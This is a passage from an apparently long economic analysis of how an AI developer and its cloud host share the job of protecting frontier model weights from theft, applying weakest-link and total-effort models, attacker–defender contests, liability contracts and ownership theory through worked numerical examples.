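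Under weakest link, choosing in turn can help if the second company can see what the first did. The first company knows that the second will match it up to some limit, so it chooses the level of defence that leads to the best equilibrium. A host could therefore rule out the worse outcomes by building its defences first and letting the developer inspect them.

Under total effort, the same openness can make a theft more likely. If the companies have $60 million and $40 million at stake and choose at the same time, the one with $60 million at stake makes all the effort and the chance of a theft is 1.7 per cent. If that company moves first, it can do nothing and leave the other to protect its own $40 million, and the chance rises to 2.5 per cent. In this case, Varian advises letting the party with less to gain per dollar of effort move first.

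### Which case fits which layer

Whether the protection from two defences adds up depends on what a thief must do to get past them. The table sorts some layers of weight security on that basis. The assignments are judgements, and a different design could change any of them.

| Part of the defence | What a thief needs | Closest case |
|---|---|---|
| Encrypted copy in the host's storage, key held by the developer | A failure by both companies | Total effort |
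| Limits on how fast data can leave the data centre, behind the access controls | A failure of both defences | Total effort |
| Login system that the host runs and the developer configures | A failure by either company | Weakest link |
| One copy in the data centre, another on the developer's laptops | A failure at either place | Weakest link |
| Two security teams watching the same traffic for the same signs | To escape the better team | Best shot |

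The match between layers and total effort is exact in the worked example. If the host's layer fails with probability e^(−x₁) and the developer's fails independently with probability e^(−x₂), the chance that both fail is e^(−(x₁ + x₂)). This result requires the failures to be independent. If one stolen administrator's password opened both the storage and the key store, the second layer would add little.

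Separate routes fit the weakest-link model less closely, which affects the comparison with single-owner hosting. The model assumes that a thief can see both defences and attacks only the weaker one, but RAND's analysis suggests that a well-funded intelligence service would try several routes. Suppose it tries the host's data centre and the developer's offices, and each holds or fails independently. The weights then survive with probability (1 − e^(−x₁))(1 − e^(−x₂)). A single owner would reduce the chance of theft to 2 per cent, as before. Two companies with equal stakes would reduce it only to 4 per cent in their best equilibrium, and with stakes of 90 and 10 it would be 11 per cent.

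Equal stakes no longer produce the effort a single owner would choose, because each company's effort is now useful without the other's. A stronger door at the data centre stops some thefts even if the developer's door stays as it was. The host pays for all of that improvement but gets only half the benefit, which is ordinary moral hazard. Equal stakes remove the problem only when one company's extra effort is useless unless the other matches it, which is true of few real defences.

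A developer may also be able to change which case it is in. Brooks's *Weak Links in the Theory of Weakest-Link Public Goods* objects to the island story because a nervous resident could build a wall around his own land. In Brooks's example, a square island is divided into two halves, each with a coast as long as two sides of the square. Enclosing one half takes three side lengths of wall. The neighbour can then protect the other half with two more, for a total of five, whereas a joint wall around the island would take four.

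A developer can add its own layer of defence inside the host's by encrypting its weights with keys the host never sees, or by using confidential computing. It pays for protection it would not need if it could trust the host, but a careless host then does less harm. The developer still relies on the host to guard the chips.

*Tactics of Attack and Defense in Physical and Digital Environments*, a paper in the *Journal of Information Warfare*, argues that defence in depth cancels much of the attacker's natural advantage, which comes from choosing when, where and how to strike and from having time to prepare. A developer and a host that turn alternative routes into successive layers therefore reduce this advantage. They also allow the more committed company to make up for the less committed one, which sets the standard when the routes are alternatives.

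### Fines, liability and negligence

Varian asked which legal rule would lead the parties to the efficient level. Under total effort, he would fine only the party that can reduce the risk most cheaply, and set the fine equal to the other party's loss. If party 1 has the lower cost, it then maximises

v₁P − v₂(1 − P) − c₁x₁

Varian's printed formula has a plus sign before v₂(1 − P), which would reward the party for a failure. The error does not affect his result, because his next line, (v₁ + v₂)P′ = c₁, is the correct condition for a minus sign. In the worked example with equal stakes, a $50 million fine would mean the developer stood to lose the full $100 million from a theft. It would then supply 4.6 units, and the chance of a theft would fall from 2 per cent to 1 per cent.

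The money could also go to the other party as compensation, which lawyers call strict liability because it does not depend on fault. The host would then lose nothing from a theft, so it would do nothing to prevent one. That does no harm here, because with constant unit costs the efficient plan needs work from only one company. For the same reason, the scheme avoids Holmström's theorem, which applies only when efficiency requires effort from everyone. Varian called the result delicate and warned that too large a payment could tempt a party to seek the injury.

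Strict liability fails badly under weakest link. Suppose the developer stands to lose $90 million in a breach and the host $10 million, and the host has to refund the developer's whole loss. The developer then has nothing to lose, so it stops working on security, which makes the host's effort useless.

Varian's answer is a negligence rule, under which a court sets a standard of care and a company that falls short of it must pay for the other's loss. (His formula for this rule has the same sign error.) Suppose the standard is the efficient 3.9 units and the developer meets it. A host with $10 million at stake would then comply, spending $3.9 million and expecting to lose another $0.2 million. If it stopped at 2.3 units, as it would without the rule, it would spend $2.3 million and expect to lose $10 million, most of it in damages. Varian adds that the standard gives both parties an obvious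 level to aim for, which helps with the problem of many equilibria, and that a negligence rule also works when efforts add up.

The court has to measure effort that is largely hidden. Investigators can establish whether a host had installed a patch, but they will struggle to measure how vigilant its staff were.

In the strict weakest-link case, the two companies would not need a court to assess their effort. If the host agreed to pay the developer $40 million after a theft, each would have $50 million at stake, and the best equilibrium would be efficient. A partial refund can therefore work even when a full refund does not. But if the defences were layers whose strengths add up, the same contract would raise the chance of a theft from 1.1 to 2 per cent.

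### An attacker who responds

The analysis so far has treated the thief as a fixed hazard, but an intelligence service can spend more when the defence is stronger or the prize is larger. Varian's paper ends with a sketch of an attacker who adjusts effort in this way, but its conclusions are unreliable. Varian assumed that extra defence brings diminishing returns, which in his formula means that extra attack brings increasing returns. The condition he gives for the attacker's best effort therefore identifies the attacker's worst choice.

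A standard alternative model sets each side's chance of winning equal to its share of total spending. If the attacker spends y and the defence spends x, both in millions of dollars, the attack succeeds with probability y/(x + y). Suppose the weights are worth $400 million to the attacker and a successful attack would cost the defender v million. The attacker chooses y to maximise 400y/(x + y) − y, while the defender chooses x to minimise its expected loss plus its spending. In equilibrium the two sides spend in proportion to their stakes, so the attack succeeds with probability 400/(400 + v).

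A single owner with a stake of $100 million spends $16 million against the attacker's $64 million, and the attack succeeds 80 per cent of the time. If two companies defend the weights and their efforts add up, the larger stake again decides the outcome. Chowdhury and Topolyan (2016, *The Attack-and-Defense Group Contests*) credit this result to the economist Kyung Hwan Baik. The attacker's chance of success is 400/450, or 89 per cent, when the two stakes are $50 million each, and 400/490, or 82 per cent, when they are $90 million and $10 million.

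Chowdhury and Topolyan solved the harder case, in which the defence is only as strong as its weakest link. All the defenders spend the same amount, and the defender with the smallest stake determines the upper limit on that amount. The attackers in the model are also a group, but only one of them spends anything in equilibrium, so the formula also applies to a single intelligence service.

| Chance that the attack succeeds | Single owner | Stakes of 50 and 50 | Stakes of 90 and 10 |
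|---|---|---|---|
| Efforts add up | 80% | 89% | 82% |
| Weakest link (best equilibrium) | 89% | 89% | 98% |

These figures are illustrations, not estimates. Nobody has measured what a state would pay for a frontier model, and real break-ins may not follow the lottery formula. The ranking from the earlier tables still holds. An uneven split does little harm when efforts add up and a great deal when security depends on the weakest link, whether or not the attacker responds.

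When defensive efforts add up, the attacker spends $64 million against a single owner but only about $40 million against two companies with equal stakes, because the theft is easier. To an outsider, a fall in attempted intrusions could therefore mean either that the defence has improved or that it has deteriorated.

The difference between one owner and two also depends on how much the weights are worth to the attacker. If they are worth $100 million, the attack succeeds 50 per cent of the time against a single owner and 67 per cent against two owners with equal stakes whose efforts add up. If they are worth $4 billion, the figures are 97.6 and 98.8 per cent, so it hardly matters who owns the data centre. Counting external harm can matter more than ownership. When the weights are worth $400 million to the attacker, making a single owner also pay for $300 million of damage to others would cut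 the success rate from 80 to 50 per cent.

### An attacker who chooses where to strike

The lottery gives each side a single total to spend, but a real attacker also decides where to spend it. After the Irish Republican Army failed to kill Margaret Thatcher with a bomb at her Brighton hotel, it announced, "We only have to be lucky once." Arce, Kovenock and Roberson (2012) quote this statement in *Weakest-Link Attacker-Defender Games With Multiple Attack Technologies* to explain why a government that must stop every attack is at a structural disadvantage.

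Clark and Konrad (2007), in *Asymmetric Conflict*, modelled a defender who has to hold every front against an attacker who needs to win only one. With enough fronts, the defender's payoff falls to zero, even if defence is easier than attack on each front. In equilibrium the defender sometimes surrenders without spending anything.

Kovenock and Roberson (2010), in *The Optimal Defense of Networks of Targets*, allowed for layers as well as fronts. In their model the attacker can take several routes. Some have a single barrier, and others have several barriers that it must all overcome. Whoever commits more force at a barrier wins there for certain. They summarise the defender's position in one number:

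α = v_D / (v_A × exposure)

Here v_D is the defender's stake and v_A is the attacker's prize. A route with n layers adds 1/n to the exposure, so a route with a single barrier adds 1.

Suppose the stake is still 100 and the prize 400, and there are five routes to the weights. With one barrier on each route, the exposure is 5 and α is 0.05. With eight layers on each, the number RAND recommends against the most determined state operations, the exposure falls to 0.625 and α rises to 0.4. In this model, the defender gains nothing on average from defending when α is below 1, as it is in both cases. In the equilibrium that Kovenock and Roberson set out, the defender makes no defence at all with probability 1 − α, which is 95 per cent of the time with single barriers and 60 per cent with eight layers. The attacker sometimes stays away only when α exceeds 1.

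According to Kovenock and Roberson, the attacker in Clark and Konrad's model strikes every front, while the attacker in their own model strikes only one, chosen at random. The difference comes from the role of luck. In Clark and Konrad's model, even a small attack has some chance of success, so the attacker does better by trying every front. RAND observes that extra operations are cheap for an intelligence service that already has its tools, which makes Clark and Konrad's model more plausible for weight theft.

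Arce and colleagues gave the attacker a second method, which does more damage for the resources it uses but can be used only in whole units. They were modelling suicide attacks; a rough counterpart for a spy agency might be a recruited insider. Their attacker still strikes at most one target, and does not always use the more efficient method when it is available.

In all three models, one player controls the whole defence, so the models describe single-owner hosting more closely than split hosting. A single owner can move money from a strong front to a weak one, but a developer cannot move its host's budget.

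Arce and colleagues also assume that neither side sees the other's choices before making its own, because defenders can conceal their resources or move them quickly. This assumption fits patrols and network monitoring better than it fits a building. An intelligence service with years to prepare can learn the position and thickness of the walls, so a defender who wants to stay unpredictable has to rely on measures that can be changed quickly.

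## Models of security contracts between a provider and its clients

A small literature studies which contracts security providers and their clients should write. Much of it concerns managed security service providers, companies that run firewalls, monitoring and other defences for many clients. A cloud host resembles such a provider because its work protects clients, here AI developers, who also have to protect themselves. None of these papers deals with AI, so applying their results to model weights is an extrapolation. They usually define social welfare as the combined payoff of the provider and its clients, which leaves out harm to third parties.

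### Refunds and payments to outsiders

Lee, Geng and Raghunathan (2013), in *Contracting Information Security in the Presence of Double Moral Hazard*, built the model closest to split hosting. It has one provider and two clients, and each client loses an amount d if an attacker gets in. The provider first offers each client a contract with a fixed fee and a refund of a share β of the client's loss, and the clients accept or refuse. Each client then chooses how much effort to put into its own defences, and the provider chooses a separate effort for each client. Nobody can see anyone else's effort.

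Let P be the chance that a client's defences hold. If the clients do not affect each other's security, the client and the provider stop working where

(1 − β)d · ∂P/∂e = marginal cost (client)

βd · ∂P/∂e = marginal cost (provider)

First-best effort requires the full d in both equations, so β would have to be 0 in the client's equation and 1 in the provider's. The provider would offer a first-best contract if one existed, because it could raise the fixed fee and keep whatever the contract saved.

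In Lee and colleagues' model, adding a budget breaker, an outsider who collects money after a breach, does not remedy double moral hazard. This holds whether the provider also pays a third party after a breach or loses money that nobody receives.

The earlier example of a $100 million theft shows why. Each unit of effort by either company lowers the risk of theft, initially 50 per cent, by one percentage point, and e units cost 0.1e² million dollars. Suppose the developer gets no refund and the host must pay $100 million to a charity after a theft. Each company then has $100 million at stake, so each supplies the first-best 5 units and the risk falls to 40 per cent. But on average the companies lose $40 million to theft, pay $40 million to the charity and spend $5 million on effort. Their combined expected cost is $85 million, compared with $46.25 million if the host refunded half the loss,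 so the host has no reason to offer the contract. The budget breaker in the earlier example solved this problem by paying the companies in advance for the right to collect, but the outsider in this model pays nothing.

If nobody receives the money, the $100 million destroyed would raise the joint cost of a theft to $200 million. First-best effort would then double to 10 units each, but the companies would still supply 5 each.

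Spillovers between clients make refunds less effective. Suppose two developers use the same host, and each unit of one developer's effort also removes half a point from the other's risk, perhaps because both rely on the same login system. Each developer's first-best effort rises to 7.5 units. The refund that minimises joint cost falls from a half to a quarter, because the developers' effort is now worth more and a smaller refund encourages it. Each developer then supplies 3.75 units, and the host supplies 1.25 units for each of them. The chance of a theft falls to about 43 per cent, but first-best effort would bring it to about 34 per cent, so the gap between the two grows from five points to more than nine.

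Lee and colleagues proved that whenever efforts add up in this way, larger spillovers between clients reduce the best refund and leave both sides further short of first best. Larger spillovers in the provider's own work raise the best refund, but the clients' shortfall still grows.

### Paying the other client

Lee and colleagues' solution is a multilateral contract in which the provider pays one client when the other is breached. Suppose developers A and B share a host and there are no spillovers. If a thief steals A's weights, the host pays B $100 million and A gets nothing. If a thief steals B's weights, the host pays A. If both thefts happen, the host makes both payments.

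Each developer therefore bears the whole loss from the theft of its own model, and the host also pays the full amount of that loss, so all three supply first-best effort. Each developer receives an average of $40 million because of thefts of the other's model, and the host can recover this by raising each developer's fixed fee by $40 million. The developers thus act as budget breakers for each other and pay in advance through their fees. Bargaining power affects only the size of the fixed fee.

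With more than two clients, the others split the payment for each breach equally, and payments for several breaches add up. If a host had 101 similar clients, each of the other 100 would receive $1 million after a $100 million theft, so no client would have much reason to hope for a breach at another.

A host may have only two frontier developers as clients, and they compete with each other. Suppose developer B would gain $40 million in business if developer A's weights were stolen. (It might gain nothing if the thief used them to launch a cheap competing service.) The contract still works as long as B cannot affect A's security, because the possible gain does not change how well B protects itself.

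The contract fails if the developers share safeguards. With the half-point spillover, each unit of B's effort reduces its expected loss from theft of its own weights by $1 million, but also reduces its expected income from a theft at A, through the host's payment and the extra business, by $0.7 million. B would therefore stop at 1.5 units. Lee and colleagues correct for spillovers by making the client that suffers the breach pay as well. Leaving aside the gain in business, A would have to pay $200 million on top of its $100 million loss, and B would collect $300 million. These payments restore B's incentive to maintain the shared safeguards, but they also triple its reward for sabotaging A in some other way.

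B could also bribe the host, as the outside budget breaker could in the earlier example. If the host cut its effort for A from 5 units to zero, B would gain $7 million on average and the host would lose $2.5 million after accounting for the effort it saved, so any bribe between $2.5 million and $7 million would leave both better off. The two developers could also cheat the host. A theft costs A $100 million and brings B the same amount, so together they lose nothing and could agree to neglect security, or stage a theft and share the proceeds.

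Rivalry would also make the companies choose less security even if they could enforce everything they agreed to. If a theft costs A $100 million and brings B $40 million in business, the three companies together lose only $60 million. They would therefore agree on less security than if B gained nothing, although the theft would harm the public just as much.

The host could avoid the rivalry by paying its thousands of ordinary customers instead. Each would receive too little to be worth corrupting. No such contract seems to exist. Hui, Ke and colleagues (2019), in *Bilateral Liability-Based Contracts in Information Security Outsourcing*, looked at contracts from eight security providers and found none that paid a third party.

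Competitors may also make poor decisions about whether to share a provider. Ciet and Verdier (2022), in *Cyber Security and Cloud Outsourcing of Payments*, modelled competing banks that can move their payment services to one cloud provider. Without cyber risk, too many banks move, because the shared network weakens competition for deposits. Cyber risk and the cost of security can instead leave too few banks on the shared system. AI developers gain no comparable network from sharing a data centre, so only the second effect readily applies to them.

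### Thefts that nobody notices

Refunds and multilateral payments both depend on somebody noticing the breach. In the model in *Outsourcing Information Security* (Cezar, Cavusoglu and Raghunathan, 2014), however, neither the client nor the provider observes breaches perfectly, and detection requires its own effort. The paper compares hiring one provider for both prevention and detection with hiring a separate provider for each.

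A single provider has a strong disincentive to detect breaches. In the worked example, a host that refunds half the loss owes $50 million for every detected theft. If the host also handles detection, each percentage point it adds to the chance of detecting a theft costs it about $225,000 in expected refunds, plus the cost of monitoring.

Poor detection also weakens the host's incentive to prevent theft. If half of all thefts go unnoticed, the host expects to pay only $25 million per theft and cuts its effort from 2.5 units to 1.25. The developer raises its effort to 3.75 because it now expects a smaller refund, so the chance of a theft stays at 45 per cent. Under the multilateral contract, the developer already bears its whole loss, so it does not raise its effort to compensate. The host cuts its effort from 5 units to 2.5, and the chance of a theft rises from 40 to 42.5 per cent. Doubling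 the payment would restore the host's effort, but it would also double what the host saves by overlooking a theft.

Hiring a second provider for detection removes the conflict of interest. But Cezar and colleagues found that it also creates new misalignments between the client and its providers, and loses the benefits of having one provider do two jobs that support each other. For example, the people who run an access system are well placed to spot an unusual login. Hiring two providers can therefore be worse than hiring one for both jobs. Cezar and colleagues proposed a third contract that improves on both arrangements in several respects.

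The assumption that someone will notice a theft is especially doubtful for frontier weights. A thief copies the file and leaves the original in place, and an intelligence service that wants to run the model in secret has no reason to reveal that it has a copy. The developer may also have mixed feelings about detection, because it can lose its lead over competitors even if the theft stays secret, but its reputation suffers only once the theft becomes known.

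### Liability that depends on the client's care

Hui and colleagues reach the first-best outcome in a different way. In their model, the provider offers a price and a compensation rule, the client accepts or refuses, and both then choose hidden efforts. If a breach occurs, an auditor can establish how much effort the client made, while the provider's effort can stay hidden.

Two of the rules in these models come from the law of negligence. Under threshold liability, the provider compensates the client in full if the client's effort reached a set level, and pays nothing otherwise. In the worked example, the threshold is 5 units of effort. A client that meets it spends $2.5 million and loses nothing in a theft, while one that falls just short bears the whole $100 million loss. The client therefore supplies exactly 5 units. The provider then has to cover the full loss, so it also supplies 5.

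Variable liability reduces compensation gradually. The share that the provider pays is

β = chance of a breach at first-best efforts / chance of a breach given the client's actual effort

If the developer supplied 4 units instead of 5, the chance of a theft would be 41 per cent, and the host would pay 40/41 (about 98 per cent) of the loss. The developer's expected compensation is $40 million whatever it does, so it bears the full cost of any extra risk it causes.

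Neither rule contradicts Holmström's theorem, because once an auditor can verify one company's effort, the contract can leave the whole loss with the other.

Both rules also work for different kinds of defence. Refunds do especially badly when a thief can get in through either company. Hui and colleagues modelled that case with a breach probability of a(1 − q₁q₂), where a is the attack rate and q₁ and q₂ are the two companies' efforts. With the cost function they used, the best refund is half the loss, even if one company's effort costs more than the other's. Each company then makes half its first-best effort, and because the efforts are multiplied together, the reduction in risk is only a quarter of the first-best reduction.

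Audit errors do less harm under the threshold rule than under variable liability, where they almost always distort effort. If an audit can miss part of the client's work, the provider can lower the threshold to compensate. The contract stays efficient as long as the possible error is smaller than the chance of a breach divided by the reduction in that chance from one more unit of effort. In the worked example that limit is 40 units, far more than the 5 the developer supplies, so the contract would stay efficient even if the auditor might overlook nearly all of the developer's work.

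This tolerance depends on the assumption that audits err only by understating effort. Hui and colleagues were considering missing logs and incomplete checklists, but a client that stood to receive $100 million might prepare records that overstated its care.

The size of the payment is a larger obstacle. Many providers limit their liability to a year's fees or less, and none of these contracts reaches first best under such a cap. If the host can owe no more than $20 million, it supplies 1 unit instead of 5, and the chance of a theft is 44 per cent even with the developer held to 5 units. Hui and colleagues found that their two contracts outperform the multilateral one under a cap, because the provider can still adjust the client's effort to suit its own reduced effort. In the worked example the multilateral contract does equally well, because neither company's effort affects the value of the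 other's.

For frontier weights, the contract might work better the other way round. The developer would bear its own loss, and the host would owe a penalty only if an audit after a theft showed that it had fallen below its own threshold. The developer would supply 5 units because it had $100 million at stake. Complying would cost the host $2.5 million, and doing no work would carry a 45 per cent chance of the penalty, so a penalty of about $6 million would be enough to make complying worthwhile.

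| Contract in the worked example | Developer's effort | Host's effort | Chance of theft | Whose effort an auditor must verify |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Host refunds half the loss | 2.5 | 2.5 | 45% | Nobody's |
| Host pays the loss to the other developer | 5 | 5 | 40% | Nobody's |
| Host pays in full if the developer met its threshold | 5 | 5 | 40% | The developer's |
| The same, with liability capped at $20 million | 5 | 1 | 44% | The developer's |
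| Host pays $6 million if it missed its own threshold | 5 | 5 | 40% | The host's |

The penalty can be this small only because thefts are so common in the example. It must be at least roughly the host's cost of complying divided by the chance that somebody notices a theft, so if people noticed one theft in ten, it would have to be about $60 million. Contracts could instead penalise poor security whenever an inspector found it, even if no theft had occurred.

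*Attack-Prevention and Damage-Control Investments in Cybersecurity* (Lam, 2016) reached a compatible conclusion about software companies and their users. Making the company liable for all damage leads it to invest too little in preventing attacks and too much in limiting their effects. A minimum standard combined with partial liability can restore efficiency.

These models also assume that money can make up for a loss. A host may not have enough money to cover the value of a frontier model, and no payment would undo a foreign government's theft of the weights. This weakens incentives less than it seems, because a penalty only has to change the host's behaviour, and a developer that cannot be fully compensated still has a reason to be careful. But the two companies would still set the threshold without counting harm to third parties.

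Spillovers between clients are easier to handle with a threshold than with a refund. Hui and colleagues considered a provider whose clients all suffer when one has a breach, and found that the provider could reach the first-best outcome by requiring more effort from each client. A government could impose such a requirement instead. Hui, Hui and Yue (2012), in *Information Security Outsourcing with System Interdependency and Mandatory Security Requirement*, found that a mandatory standard makes the provider work harder but also encourages it to take on more clients, so more of them would depend on the same systems.

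### Attackers and cloud service models

The papers discussed above treat the attacker as a fixed hazard. *Managing cloud security in the presence of strategic hacker and joint responsibility* (Wu, Kang and colleagues, 2024) instead models a cloud provider and a client firm facing a hacker who chooses how hard to attack. In the model, the hacker's effort rises and then falls across the range from infrastructure to software services, and the provider and the client free ride on each other.

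The lottery model used earlier, in which each side's chance of winning equals its share of total spending, shows when a divided defence attracts more attack spending. Suppose the weights are worth only $40 million to a thief and their loss would cost the defenders $100 million. The thief spends about $8 million against a single owner and $10 million against two companies with equal stakes whose efforts add up. In the earlier example, where the weights were worth $400 million to the attacker, it spent about $64 million against the single owner and $40 million against the two companies. A criminal may therefore spend more against a shared defence than against a single owner, while a state that values the weights more than their owners do can spend less and still succeed more often.

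Wu and colleagues also found that companies may invest too much or too little, both when they ignore the hacker's response and when their investment is compared with the social optimum. In the team models, by contrast, free riding always leads to too little effort. The lottery model can produce both errors. If the attacker's prize is $400 million and both sides choose at the same time, a single owner with $100 million at stake spends $16 million. If the attacker could see the defence before choosing, the owner would do better to spend $6.25 million, because additional spending would mostly provoke a stronger attack. If the prize is only $40 million and the attacker can again see the defence first, the owner would do better to raise its spending from about $20 million to $40 million, which would make an attack unprofitable.

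The cheaper defence against the stronger attacker would still be bad for everyone else, because it raises the chance of a successful attack from 80 to 87.5 per cent. If the owner also had to pay for $300 million of damage to the public, its best visible defence would cost $100 million. A company could therefore spend more on defence than is in its own interest and still spend far less than would be best for its country.

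Wu and colleagues proposed two contracts based on monitoring. In one, the provider monitors the client, and the client's compensation after a breach depends on the client's effort, much as under variable liability. In the other, an outside agency monitors both. The second contract suits frontier model weights better, because a developer needs assurance about its host's conduct and may not want the host to inspect the developer's operations. But the agency would need deep access to both companies, which would give a state attacker another organisation to infiltrate.

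Yang, Jacob and Raghunathan (2021), in *Cloud Service Model's Role in Provider and User Security Investment Incentives*, found that users put more effort into security when a breach would cost them more, and that a provider with low service costs can profit by cutting its own effort in response. This suggests that a host might rely on a frontier developer's exceptional caution and do less itself, although a developer large enough to negotiate its own terms could resist.

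### Contracts that last for years

Even without a refund clause, a host that expects to keep a customer for years would lose future profit if the customer left. Suppose the developer would move to another host after a theft, and the first host would lose $100 million in profit as a result. The host would then supply 5 units, and so would the developer, because it would get no refund. The new host would collect the profit that the old one lost, which makes it a kind of budget breaker.

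*A Game Theoretic Economics Framework to understanding the Information Security outsourcing Market* (Ding and Yurcik, around 2005) models a long relationship in which a client pays its security provider according to the provider's whole record of performance. The model assumes that the client always does its part, so it covers only the provider's moral hazard. Ding and Yurcik also pointed out that a short record is weak evidence of the provider's effort.

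In the worked example, a theft is only weak evidence that the host has neglected security. A developer that initially thinks its host equally likely to have supplied 5 units of effort or none should raise the probability of none to only 53 per cent after a theft. If moving were expensive, leaving on this evidence would make little sense, and a host that knew this would have less reason to fear losing the developer.

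Clement and Arce (2025), in *Dynamics of Shared Security in the Cloud*, studied that problem in a game with many periods, several users and competing cloud providers. A provider's vulnerability partly carries over from one period to the next. It rises with the amount of computing its users do and falls with the security they and the provider have built up. Each participant responds to the current state of the system, and no contract links payments to breaches.

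Users benefit from each other's security work, at least when switching providers costs nothing. But that work lowers the return on their own, so they are tempted to do less. Switching costs weaken the provider's incentives too. Clement and Arce showed that a provider can keep its users even when it is more vulnerable than a competitor and has built up less security, because leaving would cost the users too much. A developer that has designed its software around one host's chips and network may face such costs.

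Better security also encourages more use, which over time makes the provider more vulnerable again. Similarly, a frontier developer with a secure cluster might keep more models there and let more staff work with them, eventually making the cluster a more valuable target.

A developer could still use its host's performance record to decide how closely to monitor it. *Dynamic Contract Design in the Presence of Double Moral Hazard* (Tian, Astashkina and Duenyas, 2025) found that a company should monitor an agent more closely the worse the agent's past results. In that paper, "double" refers to one agent who can both shirk and hide revenue, so the result does not show what to do when both sides shirk. Thefts of weights would also be too rare to judge a host by, so the developer would need results that arrive often, such as failed inspections or late patches. The host would want the same information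 about the developer.

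## Theory of ownership: what changes when one company does both jobs

A developer that cannot get a good security contract from a host can build its own data centre, buy the host, or sell itself to a company that already has a data centre. A single owner then bears the whole private loss from a theft, and can inspect everyone who guards the weights and order changes without negotiating. The worked example assumes that this owner controls both jobs as if it did them itself, and under that assumption common ownership lowers the chance of a theft from 45 to 40 per cent. Economists who study ownership have mostly rejected that assumption.

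### The right to decide what the contract leaves out

Grossman and Hart (1986), in *The Costs and Benefits of Ownership*, define a firm by the assets it owns. No contract covers every situation, and in the situations it leaves out, the owner of an asset decides how to use it. They call this power a residual right of control. In their simplest example, a publisher orders a fixed number of copies from a printer and then wants more. If the contract does not mention a second print run, the owner of the press decides whether there will be one.

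*An economist's perspective on the theory of the firm* cites maintenance policy as another decision of this kind, and this example is closer to a developer's problem. Suppose engineers find a flaw in the firmware of some rented accelerators, and the developer wants every machine switched off until the host has fixed it. Unless the contract covers this, the host decides, and it may prefer to wait for a quiet weekend. The developer can offer to pay for a faster repair, but it has little bargaining power because it cannot move its model that week. If the developer owned the machines, it could order the shutdown itself.

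An owner also has more power than a client over individual workers. *Property Rights and the Nature of the Firm* (Hart and Moore, 1990) notes that a client who dislikes one person's work can only stop dealing with the whole supplier, while an owner can dismiss that person and keep everyone else. This power affects how people work even before anyone is dismissed. In the paper's example, a chef on a yacht can spend 100 learning a cuisine that is worth 240 to one rich passenger and nothing to anybody else. If the skipper owns the yacht, the chef must bargain with both the skipper and the passenger. He expects a third of the 240, or 80, which is less than his cost, so he does not learn the cuisine. If the passenger owns the yacht, he can replace the skipper, so the chef bargains only with the passenger. The chef then expects half, or 120, and learns the cuisine. A technician at a host faces a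 similar choice about whether to master the peculiarities of one developer's cluster.

The argument about inspection is weaker. Grossman and Hart assume that a merger makes nothing newly observable, because a company can audit a separate firm just as it could audit a subsidiary. A developer that wants to read the host's security logs could therefore negotiate the right to do so. However, they allow in a footnote that a contract may not be able to specify audit rights fully, in which case those rights stay with the owner. That exception probably matters a great deal in cloud security. A contract can provide for an annual inspection, but nobody can list in advance every record that investigators will want after a suspicious login, and the host has to protect other customers' secrets.

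### Why ownership can weaken effort

Grossman and Hart argue that a merged company can do worse than two separate ones because its owner cannot make a binding promise to let the divisions trade as before and intervene only when that helps. Nobody can specify in advance the powers the owner would be promising not to use. A manager who expects the owner to take much of the benefit of his work therefore has less reason to do it. Holmström, in *Grossman-Hart (1986) as a Theory of Markets*, adds that it matters who buys whom, because a purchase strengthens the buyer's incentives and weakens those of the other firm's former owner.

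A variant of the worked example shows how a purchase can backfire. The two companies do lasting security work, such as training guards or redesigning a network, and later bargain over how to divide the benefits. In the two-party case of Hart and Moore's model, each side counts half of its work's value inside the relationship and half of its value outside. Suppose a unit of work is worth $1 million while the companies deal with each other and $600,000 if either has to find another partner. Each company then counts $800,000 per unit and supplies 4 units, and the chance of a theft is 42 per cent.

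If the developer buys the host and can replace the host's manager at no cost, the developer counts the full $1 million and supplies 5 units. The manager can no longer take the data centre to another customer, so he counts only $500,000 and supplies 2.5 units. The chance of a theft rises slightly, to 42.5 per cent.

With these costs, the purchase makes the weights safer only if security work loses more than half its value outside the relationship. That is more likely for an isolated enclave built around one developer's cluster than for patching and monitoring that would suit any tenant. Hart and Moore's general rule is similar in that assets that are useless apart, such as a lock and its key, should have one owner, while assets that gain nothing from each other should have separate owners. Weights and data centres fall in between, because a developer can usually move its model to another building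 and the building can serve other customers.

Grossman and Hart looked for this pattern in the insurance industry, where either the insurer or the agent can own the client list. Property and casualty customers renew often, and whether they do so depends partly on service that the insurer cannot verify. Agents who own their lists generate about 65 per cent of premiums in property and casualty insurance, but only about 12 per cent in life insurance, where contracts last longer and renewal depends less on the agent. Agents thus tend to own the list where their hidden effort matters more, although the two kinds of insurance also differ in other ways. In *Grossman–Hart (1986) Goes Global*, Antràs reviews evidence from international trade that he describes as suggestive of the theory's relevance.

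These models leave out a drawback of common ownership that is particular to security. If the developer's executives make a bad request, such as relaxing a limit on outgoing data to launch a product on time, a separate host with its own reasons for keeping the limit can refuse, while the head of an internal security team may be overruled.

### Hidden effort inside one company

Holmström (1999), in *The Firm as a Subeconomy*, objected that Hart and Moore's model explains why individuals own assets but not why firms do. Taken literally, the model implies that each asset should stand alone, so that a company can tailor incentives to each person. In reality, firms own nearly everything their employees use. Holmström's explanation is that owning the assets lets a chief executive set the rules for everyone who uses them. A company that owned both the weights and the data centre could ban copies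 of the weights on laptops, move money from the building to the login system, or stop paying bonuses that discourage teams from helping each other.

The owner still depends on employees whose work it cannot measure well. In a simple model from *The Firm as a Subeconomy*, an employer sees only a reported result, x = e + m, where e is real work and m is exaggeration. Both are costly to the employee, and stronger rewards increase both. The best reward is a fraction λ/(1 + λ) of what the work is worth, where λ is the cost of exaggerating relative to the cost of working. If the two costs are equal, λ is 1 and the fraction is a half.

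In the worked example, a single owner's staff would therefore supply 2.5 units on each job instead of 5. The chance of a theft would be 45 per cent, the same as with two companies whose staff do exactly as they are told. But employees of separate companies can exaggerate too. Each company would pass on to its staff half of its own half share, so they would supply 1.25 units, and the chance of a theft would be 47.5 per cent. Merging would still lower the chance of a theft, but by 2.5 percentage points instead of 5.

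Holmström also considers employees with more than one task. A security department can easily count the patches it installs, but not the odd requests that an alert engineer questions. Because employees can exaggerate work that is hard to measure, the employer has to keep rewards for it low. It then has to lower rewards for easily measured work too, or employees would neglect everything else. The same problem can arise among the executives of a company that trains, sells and protects its own models. They see sales figures every day but may never learn of a theft, so they may favour the product over security.

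Poor measurement can also be a reason to own the asset. In another of Holmström's examples, a company wants to buy a hard-to-measure service from a worker at a second company, but cannot see how that company pays him. If exaggeration is easy enough, the buyer does better to stop paying for the service. It must then go without or try to buy the asset the worker uses. A developer is in much the same position if it wants a host's guards to be vigilant but does not know what the host rewards them for.

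### Harm that a single owner ignores

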